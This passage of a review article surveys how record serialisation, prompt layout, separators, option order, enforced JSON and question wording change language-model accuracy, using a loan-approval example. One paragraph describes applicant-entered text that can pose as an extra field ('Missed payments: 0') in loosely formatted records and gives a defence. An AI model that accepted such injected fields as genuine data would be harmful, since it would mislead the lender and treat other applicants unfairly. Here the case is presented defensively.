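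The officer can avoid most of this difficulty by doing the arithmetic beforehand. Repaying 8,000 over 24 months takes about 333 a month before interest, which is 11.5% of this applicant's income. Ordinary code can calculate that figure and add it to the record, so the model only has to read it.

### Reasoning from many statements

The fixed template was also partly prose and did as well as JSON, so the clinical notes don't show that prose in itself is bad for models. A test with logic puzzles helps to separate the effect of sentences from the effect of loose wording.

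*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sets of statements that each offer two possibilities, such as "either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The model must decide whether all the statements can be true together and, if so, give an arrangement that satisfies them. Software can solve such puzzles quickly and check any answer exactly.

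The researchers tested four reasoning models (Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B) on puzzles put into words with six templates. One template stated the logic directly, and the others turned it into teams, party guests, letters passed between people, room lights or locked doors. Accuracy was about the same with all six. When the researchers had a language model rewrite each statement as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy fell by about 25 points on puzzles with a similar number of statements. Detective stories were the hardest, apparently because they tend to state things indirectly.

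A model also checked each paragraph by turning it back into a statement and comparing the result with the original. About 95% of statements passed on the first attempt, but 3.3% kept failing and went into the stories as template sentences. So the stories mostly contained the right information, and Es-sebbani and colleagues report that models could recover the statements when explicitly asked to.

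The 25-point difference should not be generalised to all prose. Sentences did no harm when each one stated a single fact in a fixed pattern. Accuracy fell when the model had to extract the facts from paragraphs, and this kind of puzzle magnifies the effect because one misread statement can change the answer. A model that misreads 1% of statements will get all of them right in 61% of puzzles with 50 statements, but it would get all seven fields of a loan record right 93% of the time. Any errors in the stories that the checking model missed would accumulate in the same way. Longer inputs may also have lowered accuracy because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of room before finishing it, which Phi-4-reasoning-plus often did even with templates.

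A plain paragraph about one applicant should therefore lose much less than a detective story with 50 clues. But if the officer gives the model a bank's full lending rules along with the record, the task becomes more like the puzzle, and the case for stating each rule and fact in a regular form gets stronger.

### Predicting a patient's outcome

To make a prediction from a record, a model has to weigh many facts that each carry a little information, because the answer isn't in the record. Missing one fact may not matter much, so results on the effect of format are less clear.

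Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, a later project from the lead researcher of *TabLLM*, compared formats for hospital records with thousands of entries. They used a dataset of 6,739 patients and 15 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Their default was a plain list with one medical code description per line, keeping only the latest entry for each code. The alternatives were:

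- Markdown, which marks headings and bullet points with plain characters such as # and -
- JSON
- YAML, which writes each field as a name, a colon and a value, and uses indentation to show which fields belong together
- XML, which encloses each value between a pair of named tags

Each version could use at most 8,192 tokens, so a notation that uses more of them for punctuation and tags leaves less room for the patient's history.

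The model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The researchers trained a logistic regression on those numbers to make each prediction, so the model itself didn't answer any questions. The table gives the AUC, with the number of tasks in each group. The last column, calculated from the group results, weights every task equally.

| Format | Hospital stays (3) | Lab results (5) | New diagnoses (6) | Chest X-ray (1) | Average of the four groups | Average of the 15 tasks |
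|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| Markdown | 0.773 | 0.859 | 0.725 | 0.694 | 0.763 | 0.777 |
| JSON | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.690 | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| YAML | 0.773 | 0.863 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.761 | 0.777 |
| XML | 0.771 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.759 | 0.777 |

Hegselmann and colleagues average the four task groups, which puts the list slightly ahead. That average gives the single chest X-ray task as much weight as all six diagnosis tasks together. If every task counts equally, the list comes last. Either way, the differences are well inside the margin of error, which is about 0.025 on the published averages, so the results don't favour any format.

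The comparison varied content as well as format. The researchers designed the Markdown version by hand. It gave the last three values of common measurements, left out implausible ones, labelled the rest low, normal or high, and included the dates of visits. They then converted it into JSON, YAML and XML. The advantage of these four versions on lab results may well come from the extra readings and labels. The content of the record mattered more here than the notation. The published averages for the four versions, which had the same underlying content apart from what the token limit cut off, differ by at most 0.005. Switching the plain list from the latest entry for each code to the earliest one lowered the average from 0.769 to 0.721, about ten times as much.

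Two older embedding models, based on Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, lost accuracy when the plain list filled all 8,192 tokens, and often did better with Markdown or shorter inputs. This is unlikely to affect results for a record with seven fields, but it could if an officer pastes in ten years of bank statements.

#### When the model gives the prediction itself

A regression trained on thousands of patients can learn to compensate for an awkward format, much as training narrowed the gaps between serialisations in *TabLLM*, but a model that answers directly has no such training. Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested direct answers in *REACT-LLM*, using intensive care records. They asked models to predict seven outcomes, including death in hospital and kidney injury, from five versions of the same data: comma-separated values, JSON, tables in LaTeX (a typesetting language), template sentences and a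 flowing narrative.

No single format was best for all four models. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with comma-separated values and relatively badly with both kinds of prose. Qwen3-235B did best with JSON and worst with comma-separated values, with a gap of up to 0.064 on one of the three measures. Gemini 2 Flash did best with the narrative, which raised its AUC by 0.051 over comma-separated values. The small Qwen3-8B did well with both JSON and the narrative.

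Wang and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, large proprietary models work best with comma-separated values, open models with JSON and small models with narrative. Four models are too few to support such general rules. The categories are also doubtful, since the comparison treats o3-mini as a large model and Gemini 2 Flash as a small one, while the description of the experiment groups o3-mini with a Gemini Flash model as reasoning models. Their explanation, that each type of model does best with the formats most common in its training data, is plausible but untested.

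A gain of 0.05 in AUC from rearranging the same data is several times the spread between notations in the embedding study. A difference that large can decide which model looks better in a comparison. The researchers gave all 15 models in their main ranking the narrative version, which suited some better than others. In that ranking, conventional statistical models trained on patient records beat the language models almost everywhere, usually by a wide margin. A better format for each model might have narrowed the gap, though a gain of 0.05 would not have closed most of it.

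### Deciding on loans

*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the loan officer's problem. It used three sets of loan records, from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with between 614 and 1,451 applicants in each. The ten models it tested are now old and fairly weak. They were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, both released in 2024, and two versions of FinMA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on financial text.

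The formats tested included JSON, a list, HTML, LaTeX and three kinds of sentence. The first kind of sentence follows the template "The [name] is [value]". The second, called GReaT, joins the fields with commas, as in "age is 34, term is 24 months". The third, called LIFT, reads more like something a person would write, such as "A 34-year-old is applying for a loan of 8,000 over 24 months."

They scored accuracy by F1, which for one class of applicant combines two shares: how many of the model's predictions of that class were right, and how many members of the class it found. The weighted version averages this over both classes according to their size. For fairness they used two measures of the gap between men and women:

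- Statistical parity compares the share of all men that the model approves with the share of all women. There is no gap if P(approve | man) = P(approve | woman).
- Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison only among applicants whose correct label is favourable, so a gap means that the model turns down good applicants of one sex more often.

No serialisation was the most accurate across all models and datasets, let alone best on both accuracy and fairness. On the Ghanaian data, the top results came from GReaT with one model and LIFT with another. On the German data, they came from the finance models with the list and the plain template. On the US data, one of the Gemma models had the top results with every serialisation except LIFT. Azime and colleagues summarise GReaT and LIFT as giving higher accuracy and wider gaps between the sexes, but also found that more natural wording didn't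 consistently help.

Performance was also poor overall. With JSON and no worked examples, most models scored no better than a rule that approves everyone or one that rejects everyone, and none beat a logistic regression. With other serialisations, only a few models beat the regression, and only modestly. Adding two to eight worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 4.9% to 59.6% in relative terms, and the serialisations then differed only modestly.

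The fairness results are harder to trust because chance alone produced large gaps between men and women. One of the researchers' baselines was a program that approves applicants at random, and so treats men and women alike. Its gap in equal opportunity was still 0.38 on the German data and 0.35 on the US data. The test used a fifth of each dataset, between 123 and 290 people, and women were a minority of them. With JSON, the largest gap for any language model was 0.17, less than half of what random decisions produced. Differences of just over 0.10 between serialisations, which the researchers report for some settings with worked examples, could easily be chance as well.

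A rule that approves everyone or rejects everyone has a gap of zero on both measures, because it gives men and women the same answer. Llama 3 8B also scored 0.00 on both measures on all three datasets, which would happen if it gave nearly every applicant the same decision. A serialisation could therefore appear to make a model fairer by making it worse at telling applicants apart.

So this study gives the officer little help in choosing between a list and sentences, but it does show how to test the choice. She would need the bank's own past loans, enough applicants of each sex that a program deciding at random would show a gap near zero, and a conventional credit model as a standard to beat. Even if the text leaves out sex, she should measure the gap, since other fields can be related to sex.

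### Answering as a described person

Researchers and companies sometimes give a model a record of a particular person and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model imitates the person's choices well when the record is written as a life story.

The researchers had data on 522 Korean adults in their thirties, with 65 items on each person's education, family, tastes and experience of the arts. For both an art exhibition and a concert, the participants had said whether they would go at the normal price and whether they would go if they could set the price themselves. Those who said yes to the second question also named an amount. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B either the list of 65 items or a biographical narrative built from the same items, then asked the models the same questions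 in Korean. Before each later question, they replaced the model's earlier answers with the person's real answers.

GPT-4o answered all four yes-or-no questions more accurately with the list, by between 1.3 and 5.2 points. Results for Llama and Qwen were less consistent. Accuracy was higher with the list in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question, and the average advantage across all twelve was 1.4 points.

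The difference looks much bigger in the overall score, which counts a person only if the model matched all of their answers, including the exact amount of money. The results with a basic prompt, given as numbers of people, were as follows.

| Model | All answers right, list | All answers right, life story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 of 522 | 1 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 of 522 | 2 of 522 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 23 of 522 | 7 of 522 |

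GPT-4o failed for at least 96% of people with either format, so saying it did 21 times as well with the list is correct but rather misleading. Choi and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences that add up over several questions. That explanation is reasonable, and the direction of the gap held when they changed the prompting method. The list did better than the story in seven of the nine combinations of model and method, and tied with it in the other two.

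The list had no clear advantage in reproducing group-level patterns, which may matter more to a survey company than individual answers. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the human answers and another to the simulated ones, then compared which personal characteristics were significant in each. An overlap of 1 would mean the same set of characteristics. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's overlap was 0.67 from the list and 0.60 from the story, while Qwen's was 0.20 and 0.67. The story may lose details that matter for one person's answer but keep the broad features that shape a group's, though this is only a guess, given three models and such a coarse measure.

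### What each notation costs

Companies that run models usually charge by the token. In the vital-signs experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the average patient's readings took 745 tokens as JSON-like records, 551 as sentences in the fixed template and 1,480 as notes. The template used fewer tokens than JSON because JSON repeats the field names, quotation marks and brackets in every record, while the template mentions the patient's age only once and writes blood pressure as a single pair of numbers.

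For a single flat record, there is little to save. The plain list of the loan applicant's seven fields is already valid YAML, and a Markdown list would add only a hyphen to each line. Notation starts to matter when there are many records with the same fields. TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) is a recent format for that situation. It writes the field names once and then gives one row per record, as in this invented example:

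```
applicants[3]{age,monthly_income,amount_requested,missed_payments}:
  34,2900,8000,1
  51,4100,12000,0
  27,2300,5000,2
```

Another format, TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation), defines a structure once under a name and then writes each record as a short instance of it.

The largest test of how such formats affect accuracy is by McMillan (2026). *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) reports that McMillan ran 9,649 trials in which 11 models had to write database queries, with YAML, Markdown, JSON and TOON as the formats. Format had no significant effect on overall accuracy (χ² = 2.45, p = 0.484), though changing it moved individual models' accuracy by between −7.7% and +2.7%. The accuracy gap between the leading proprietary models and the open ones was 21 points.

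A result like this limits how different the formats can be, though it doesn't prove that they are equal. If the trials were independent and divided evenly, each format had about 2,400 of them, and a difference of more than about 3 points between two formats would probably have shown up. The figures for single models are less certain. An even split leaves about 220 trials for each model with each format, so a difference of several points could arise by chance, and the most extreme result among 11 models will look large even if format has no effect. Using the same questions for every format would reduce that uncertainty. The range alone doesn't establish that any of the models are sensitive to notation, though some may be.

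Kutschka and Geiger ran their own tests on a harder kind of task, in which a model reads descriptions of software tools, writes a request to one of them and reads the result, sometimes many times over. They used five set-ups of open models, including Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama 4 Scout. When they replaced JSON only in the text that the models read, the average changes were these:

| Format | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
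|---|---|---|
| TOON | 2% to 18% | a loss of 1 to 9 points |
| TRON | 0% to 27% | from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14 |

Individual results can differ widely from the averages. On one benchmark, TOON cut the accuracy of Mistral-Small-24B from 89% to 53%. On another, the same model gained 13 points with TOON and used 29% fewer tokens. TRON sometimes used up to 21% more tokens than JSON, because its definitions added more tokens than they saved when there was little repetition.

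Asking the models to write in the compact format as well was riskier. When software couldn't parse a request, the model had to try again, and the extra attempts cancelled out the token savings. For Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, total token use was 8% higher with TOON than with JSON, and 11% higher with TRON. The loan officer doesn't need to take this risk, since she wants only a one-word decision.

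A compact notation can also make it harder to tell data from structure. Kutschka and Geiger cite Alshaer's finding that text from an outsider can pass for extra fields in TOON, because the format has no explicit marks around values. Suppose an applicant enters the purpose of the loan as "car", starts a new line and types "Missed payments: 0". Software that writes JSON correctly keeps all of that inside one pair of quotation marks, but in a plain list the second line looks like another field. Removing line breaks from the applicant's text solves this particular problem.

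When a prompt describes only one applicant, TOON saves too few tokens to justify using an unfamiliar format. A bank that puts hundreds of past loans into one prompt would save more, but it should first give the model it plans to use a sample of the same data in both TOON and JSON and compare the answers.

| What the model must do | Option favoured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | JSON or a fixed template, ahead of free notes | Fairly strong: all 17 set-ups did worse with notes, though the notes were longer and contained other text |
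| Calculate, compare or count | A fixed template or JSON, ahead of free notes | Fairly strong against notes; weak for choosing between the template and JSON |
| Reason from many statements | Any fixed template, ahead of a story | Moderate: a large effect, but four models and one kind of puzzle |
| Predict a health outcome | None in general; the best format differs by model | Moderate that no format wins everywhere; weak for any rule about types of model |
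| Decide on a loan | None | Weak: old models, small test groups and fairness gaps no larger than chance |
| Answer as a described person | A list of attributes, slightly ahead of a life story | Weak: three models, with an average difference of 1.4 points on yes-or-no questions |
| Read many similar records cheaply | TOON or TRON, if a test on the chosen model shows no loss | Moderate for the saving; the effect on accuracy varies widely by model and task |

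## Laying out the prompt

After turning the record into text, the loan officer has to arrange the rest of the prompt around it. She may include past decisions as worked examples, list the permitted answers and specify the form of the reply. The two invented layouts below contain the same past decisions and the same applicants, with each applicant's record shortened to three fields.

```
Choose A or B. Reply with the letter only.

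Applicant: income 4,100; amount 12,000; missed payments 0
A. Approve
B. Decline
Answer: A

Applicant: income 2,300; amount 9,000; missed payments 3
A. Approve
B. Decline
Answer: B

Applicant: income 2,900; amount 8,000; missed payments 1
A. Approve
B. Decline
Answer:
```

```
Choose 1 or 2. Reply with a JSON object with one key, "answer".
###
APPLICANT - income 2,300; amount 9,000; missed payments 3
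(1) Decline  (2) Approve
ANSWER - {"answer": 1}
###
APPLICANT - income 4,100; amount 12,000; missed payments 0
(1) Decline  (2) Approve
ANSWER - {"answer": 2}
###
APPLICANT - income 2,900; amount 8,000; missed payments 1
(1) Decline  (2) Approve
ANSWER -
```

The second layout changes eight things: the capitalisation, the separator after each name, the spacing of the options, the answer labels, the order of the options, the order of the examples, the separator between examples and the form of the reply. With two settings for each, the officer could write 256 layouts without changing any fact about an applicant.

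### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that estimates how much a model's accuracy varies across prompt layouts. It measures this variation as the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

The researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building layouts. A basic field has a name, a separator and a gap for the text. The rules vary the separator, the capitals in the name, the spacing between fields, and the numerals and brackets in lists. They never replace a name with a synonym, and they exclude odd combinations, such as a line break after each name when the fields themselves share a line. If the answer labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

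Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs. FormatSpread saves most of them with a method called Thompson sampling. For each layout i, it counts the questions tried so far, N_i, and the correct answers, S_i, and describes the layout's unknown accuracy by a probability distribution:

accuracy of layout i ~ Beta(α + S_i, β + N_i − S_i)

The constants α and β encode a starting guess based on the accuracy of the task's original layout. In each round, the program draws a random value from every layout's distribution and tests the layout with the highest draw on another batch of questions. A layout with few tests has a wide distribution, so it can still be picked, while one that keeps failing soon stops being picked. The program uses the first half of its budget to look for the best layout and the second half to look for the worst. With 51,200 runs, 16% of the full number,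 its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget equally among the layouts gave an estimate within 4 points.

The often-quoted gap of 76 points between the best and worst layouts comes from LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, answering classification questions with worked examples in the prompt. Typical gaps were much smaller, with a median of 7.5 points across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models when each of 53 tasks was tried in ten random layouts. A search of 320 layouts found a median gap of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B, and a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2 for GPT-3.5. Part of the rise for LLaMA-2 comes from trying more layouts, which can only widen the gap.

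Sclar and colleagues found no layouts that were good in general. A layout that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tuning a prompt one character at a time doesn't look promising either. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores were in random order.

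One of their examples shows how much can depend on the way researchers read the model's answers. The task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. When the researchers took the most probable of the permitted labels as the model's answer, accuracy was 4% with colons after "passage" and "answer" and 83% without them. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons had probably pushed the model towards particular wrong labels. But when the researchers checked the text the model wrote, accuracy was 61% with the colons and 33% without them.

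### The character between worked examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, comma, hash and question mark. With a question mark, the loan examples would be joined as "Answer: A?Applicant: income 2,300".

The three multiple-choice benchmarks were MMLU (57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (harder school science questions) and CommonsenseQA. The table gives the spread in points, calculated from the published score for each character.

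| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

The effect was large on MMLU for every model, but very small for Qwen2.5 7B on the other two benchmarks. The larger Llama model was no less sensitive overall than the smaller one.

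Two characters account for most of GPT-4o's gap. It scored 33% with question marks between the examples, 49% with colons, and between 61% and 79% with the other 28 characters. For the open models, Su and colleagues could compare the probabilities of the answer letters, but for GPT-4o they had to use their own filter to extract a letter from its written reply. The published scores don't show how often the filter found no letter, so some of the drop may come from correct answers in an unexpected form.

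Su and colleagues recommend separating examples with a line break or an exclamation mark, which both did well on the open models. For GPT-4o, the exclamation mark was the third-worst choice and the line break was slightly below average. They also recommend stating in the prompt which separator is used. This raised average scores, for example from 52% to 78% for Llama 3.1 70B on CommonsenseQA, but it didn't reliably make models less sensitive to the choice of separator. On the same benchmark, the spread in scores for Llama 3.1 8B grew from 29 to 46 points.

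Tests on newer models show smaller effects, with exceptions. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) moved a set of definitions around the prompt and also rewrote them as JSON. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 97.9% and 99.2% throughout. GPT-5.5 scored 100% every time, so the task was too easy to reveal any effect on it. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off fell from 91% to 79% when the definitions were in JSON, although the paper treats layout as a minor matter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown, tables, plain text and prose. Plain text was the best layout for Sonnet 5 at one prompt length and the worst for Claude Haiku at another.

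### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

A model can lose marks because it chose the wrong answer or because the scoring software couldn't find an answer in its reply. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured these separately. He tested four models available by 2024 on seven sets of questions, using five layouts:

- a plain request for the answer
- strict JSON
- named fields
- named fields between begin and end markers
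- some reasoning followed by the answer

With 200 questions from each set and five runs of each prompt, this produced 140,000 replies.

The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the spread in accuracy across the five layouts. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the spread in parseability, the share of replies from which the software could extract an answer. Replies from which it could not extract an answer counted as wrong. The table gives averages over the seven sets, in percentage points.

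| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. The instruction forbade Markdown, but 85.3% of its replies began with a code fence, the row of backticks that programmers put around code. The software could read only 2.8% of its replies, and 0.7% were correct. A parser that removed the fence might have recovered many of the others. Mehta also cut off every reply at 24 tokens, which is very short for a layout that requires reasoning and may have caused some of the failures.

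Prompt length could also have explained the differences, since some layouts need more words. Mehta therefore padded the prompts with blank space to the same number of characters. Token counts still differed, but they were within 5% of each other in 61.2% of the groups of matching prompts. Average FSI was 39.4 points in those groups and 39.1 overall, so length probably mattered little, although the padding is itself a change of layout.

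Mehta estimates that an extra 10 points of parseability went with about 8 extra points of accuracy, after allowing for the model, question set and layout. Some of that relationship is built into the scoring:

accuracy = parseability × accuracy among readable replies

The regression alone therefore can't show that a layout left the model's choice of answer unchanged. That requires checking accuracy among the readable replies, and this accuracy can also be misleading if the model formats its replies properly only on easy questions.

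Suppose two loan layouts each have 70% accuracy on 100 past applicants. With the first, the software can read every reply, but 30 are wrong. With the second, 2 replies are wrong and 28 are unreadable. The first layout's 30 mistakes would reach applicants unnoticed, while the officer can rerun the 28 unreadable cases or repair the parser. The two kinds of failure are no longer separate if the bank's software treats an unreadable reply as a refusal, because an applicant would then be refused a loan over a stray code fence.

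Failures as complete as Phi-4's now seem to be rare for short answers. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), only 91 of 27,280 one-word answers in various formats were unrecoverable, 56 of them in YAML and one in JSON. The parser was forgiving and used the raw text when a reply broke the format.

### The order of options and examples

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a clear example of a preference for option A in Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, the model chose A regardless of where the correct answer, heat, was listed. When heat was at B, the model gave it a probability of 44% and gave the wrong answer at A 56%.

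Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the four accuracies. The table gives the spread in points for five of the eight models, with their extended thinking modes off.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with 5 examples | Step by step | Step by step, with 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
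| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the pattern is weak beyond the smallest model, which was clearly the worst. When answering directly, Qwen3 235B was more affected than Qwen3 8B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced bias more consistently than using a larger model, though it didn't help GPT-5.2. The results outside English are less reassuring. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the spread was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3 32B in Arabic.

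As with rewording, a small difference in the overall result can hide changes in individual answers that cancel out. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used questions about social bias with an "unknown" option. With one fixed option order, the overall share of "unknown" answers differed by only 0.21 points from the average over all positions, but the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options moved.

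Position bias can also go undetected when accuracy is too high or too low. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect the bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that shows no bias on easy questions may therefore still show it on borderline loans.

Including worked examples in a prompt requires further layout choices. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models to rate 200 film-review sentences from 1 to 5, with 25 examples in the prompt. They measured the flip rate, the share of sentences whose rating changed when the layout changed.

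| Change | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the numbers, so that 1 means very positive | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Reorder the examples | 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 33.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Put some or all examples after the sentence | 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The reversal row compares two prompts, while the other rows count a change between any of three or more, which raises their rates. A scale on which 1 is the best rating is also unconventional, so the reversal changes the prompt's content to some extent.

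These runs used temperature zero, but the researchers measured the noise floor only at temperature 0.7, where two runs of an identical prompt gave different ratings for up to 16% of sentences. Reversing the numbers caused significantly more flips than repeating the prompt in six of the ten models. The effect of moving the examples is harder to attribute to noise, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came after the sentence. For the loan officer, putting past decisions before the new applicant is safer.

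### Requiring an answer in JSON

The officer can ask for JSON in the prompt, or she can use software that enforces it. At each step, the enforcing software removes every token that would break the format and shares out the probability among the rest:

p(token | grammar) ∝ p(token) × (1 if the token is allowed, 0 if not)

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much each step reduces accuracy. They tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic questions, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. When a reply broke the format, they tried other ways of finding the answer in it, so the losses they report come mainly from wrong answers rather than unreadable ones.

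Average accuracy was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt asked for one and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the drop therefore came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did not lose accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. However, enforced XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforced JSON did not have this effect.

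*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about whether asking for a format or enforcing it does more harm to accuracy. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies used mostly different models, and an average over six models can hide a large loss from enforcement in one of them, so both may be right about the models they tested.

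How much a format lets a model reason before answering may matter more than the format's punctuation. On hard maths problems in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini got 60% right when it reasoned freely. Using its ordinary JSON mode lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and an elaborate JSON instruction lowered it by 26. Forcing the model to reply through a function call, a structured request to another program, reduced accuracy to 10%, because the model usually filled in the request without writing any reasoning first.

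Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second request. Results were significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2. The officer could do the same if she wants the model to work through an application before deciding. If she wants only APPROVE or DECLINE, JSON has no written reasoning to disrupt, and the losses on maths problems probably overstate the risk.

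## Wording the question

After settling the record and the layout, the officer still has to phrase the question. In conversation, people might treat the five versions below as the same question.

| Wording | Does it ask the same thing as the first? |
|---|---|
| Should the bank approve this loan? | (the reference) |
| Should the bank grant this loan? | Yes, "grant" is a synonym here |
| Hi, could you tell me whether the bank should approve this loan? | Yes, only the tone and sentence structure differ |
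| Is this applicant creditworthy? | No, it asks about the person and not about this loan |
| Is this applicant likely to repay? | No, it asks for a prediction and not a decision |

"Creditworthy" describes someone's general fitness to borrow. A person who earns 2,900 a month may be creditworthy and still have asked to borrow too much, so a model could reasonably answer yes when asked whether the person is creditworthy and no to the first question.

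"Likely to repay" is a lower standard than "should be approved". Suppose, for illustration, that the bank earns 800 if the applicant repays and loses 4,000 on average if the applicant doesn't. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank's expected gain is 800p − 4,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above about 83%. A model can therefore consistently answer that an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying is likely to repay and that the bank should decline the loan.

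The wording also determines how the officer can check the answer. The bank can look up whether past borrowers repaid, but whether it should have approved them depends on its lending policy, which the prompt has to state. "Should the bank decline this loan?" would change a word and also reverse the question's polarity, so it is a matter of framing.

### Paraphrased instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of paraphrasing, with about 6.5 million model answers. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left an average of 175 to 240 valid wordings per task. For another 14 tasks, they used human-written paraphrases. The main test covered 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, all now old, and a smaller test covered OpenAI models. Each model answered 100 questions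 under each wording.

To find out whether different wordings ranked the models in the same order, they calculated Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ(R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of wordings, n is the number of models, R_i is the sum of model i's ranks across the wordings, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every wording produces the same ranking, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks.

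Mizrahi and colleagues found that wording had a statistically significant effect on performance in 21 of 25 tasks. On one of the harder tasks, a model called T0pp ranked first of eleven under one wording and ninth under another. This is not a typical example, because they chose the two wordings whose rankings agreed least, and 175 wordings make more than 15,000 pairs. A score based on 100 questions also has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way, so models of similar ability will sometimes change places by chance.

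Changing a single word could greatly affect performance, but not in a predictable direction. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average, but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model from the same family, by 46%.

#### How much of this is scoring?

Many of these tasks counted a reply as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models, including Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 mini, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the way they asked for a reply.

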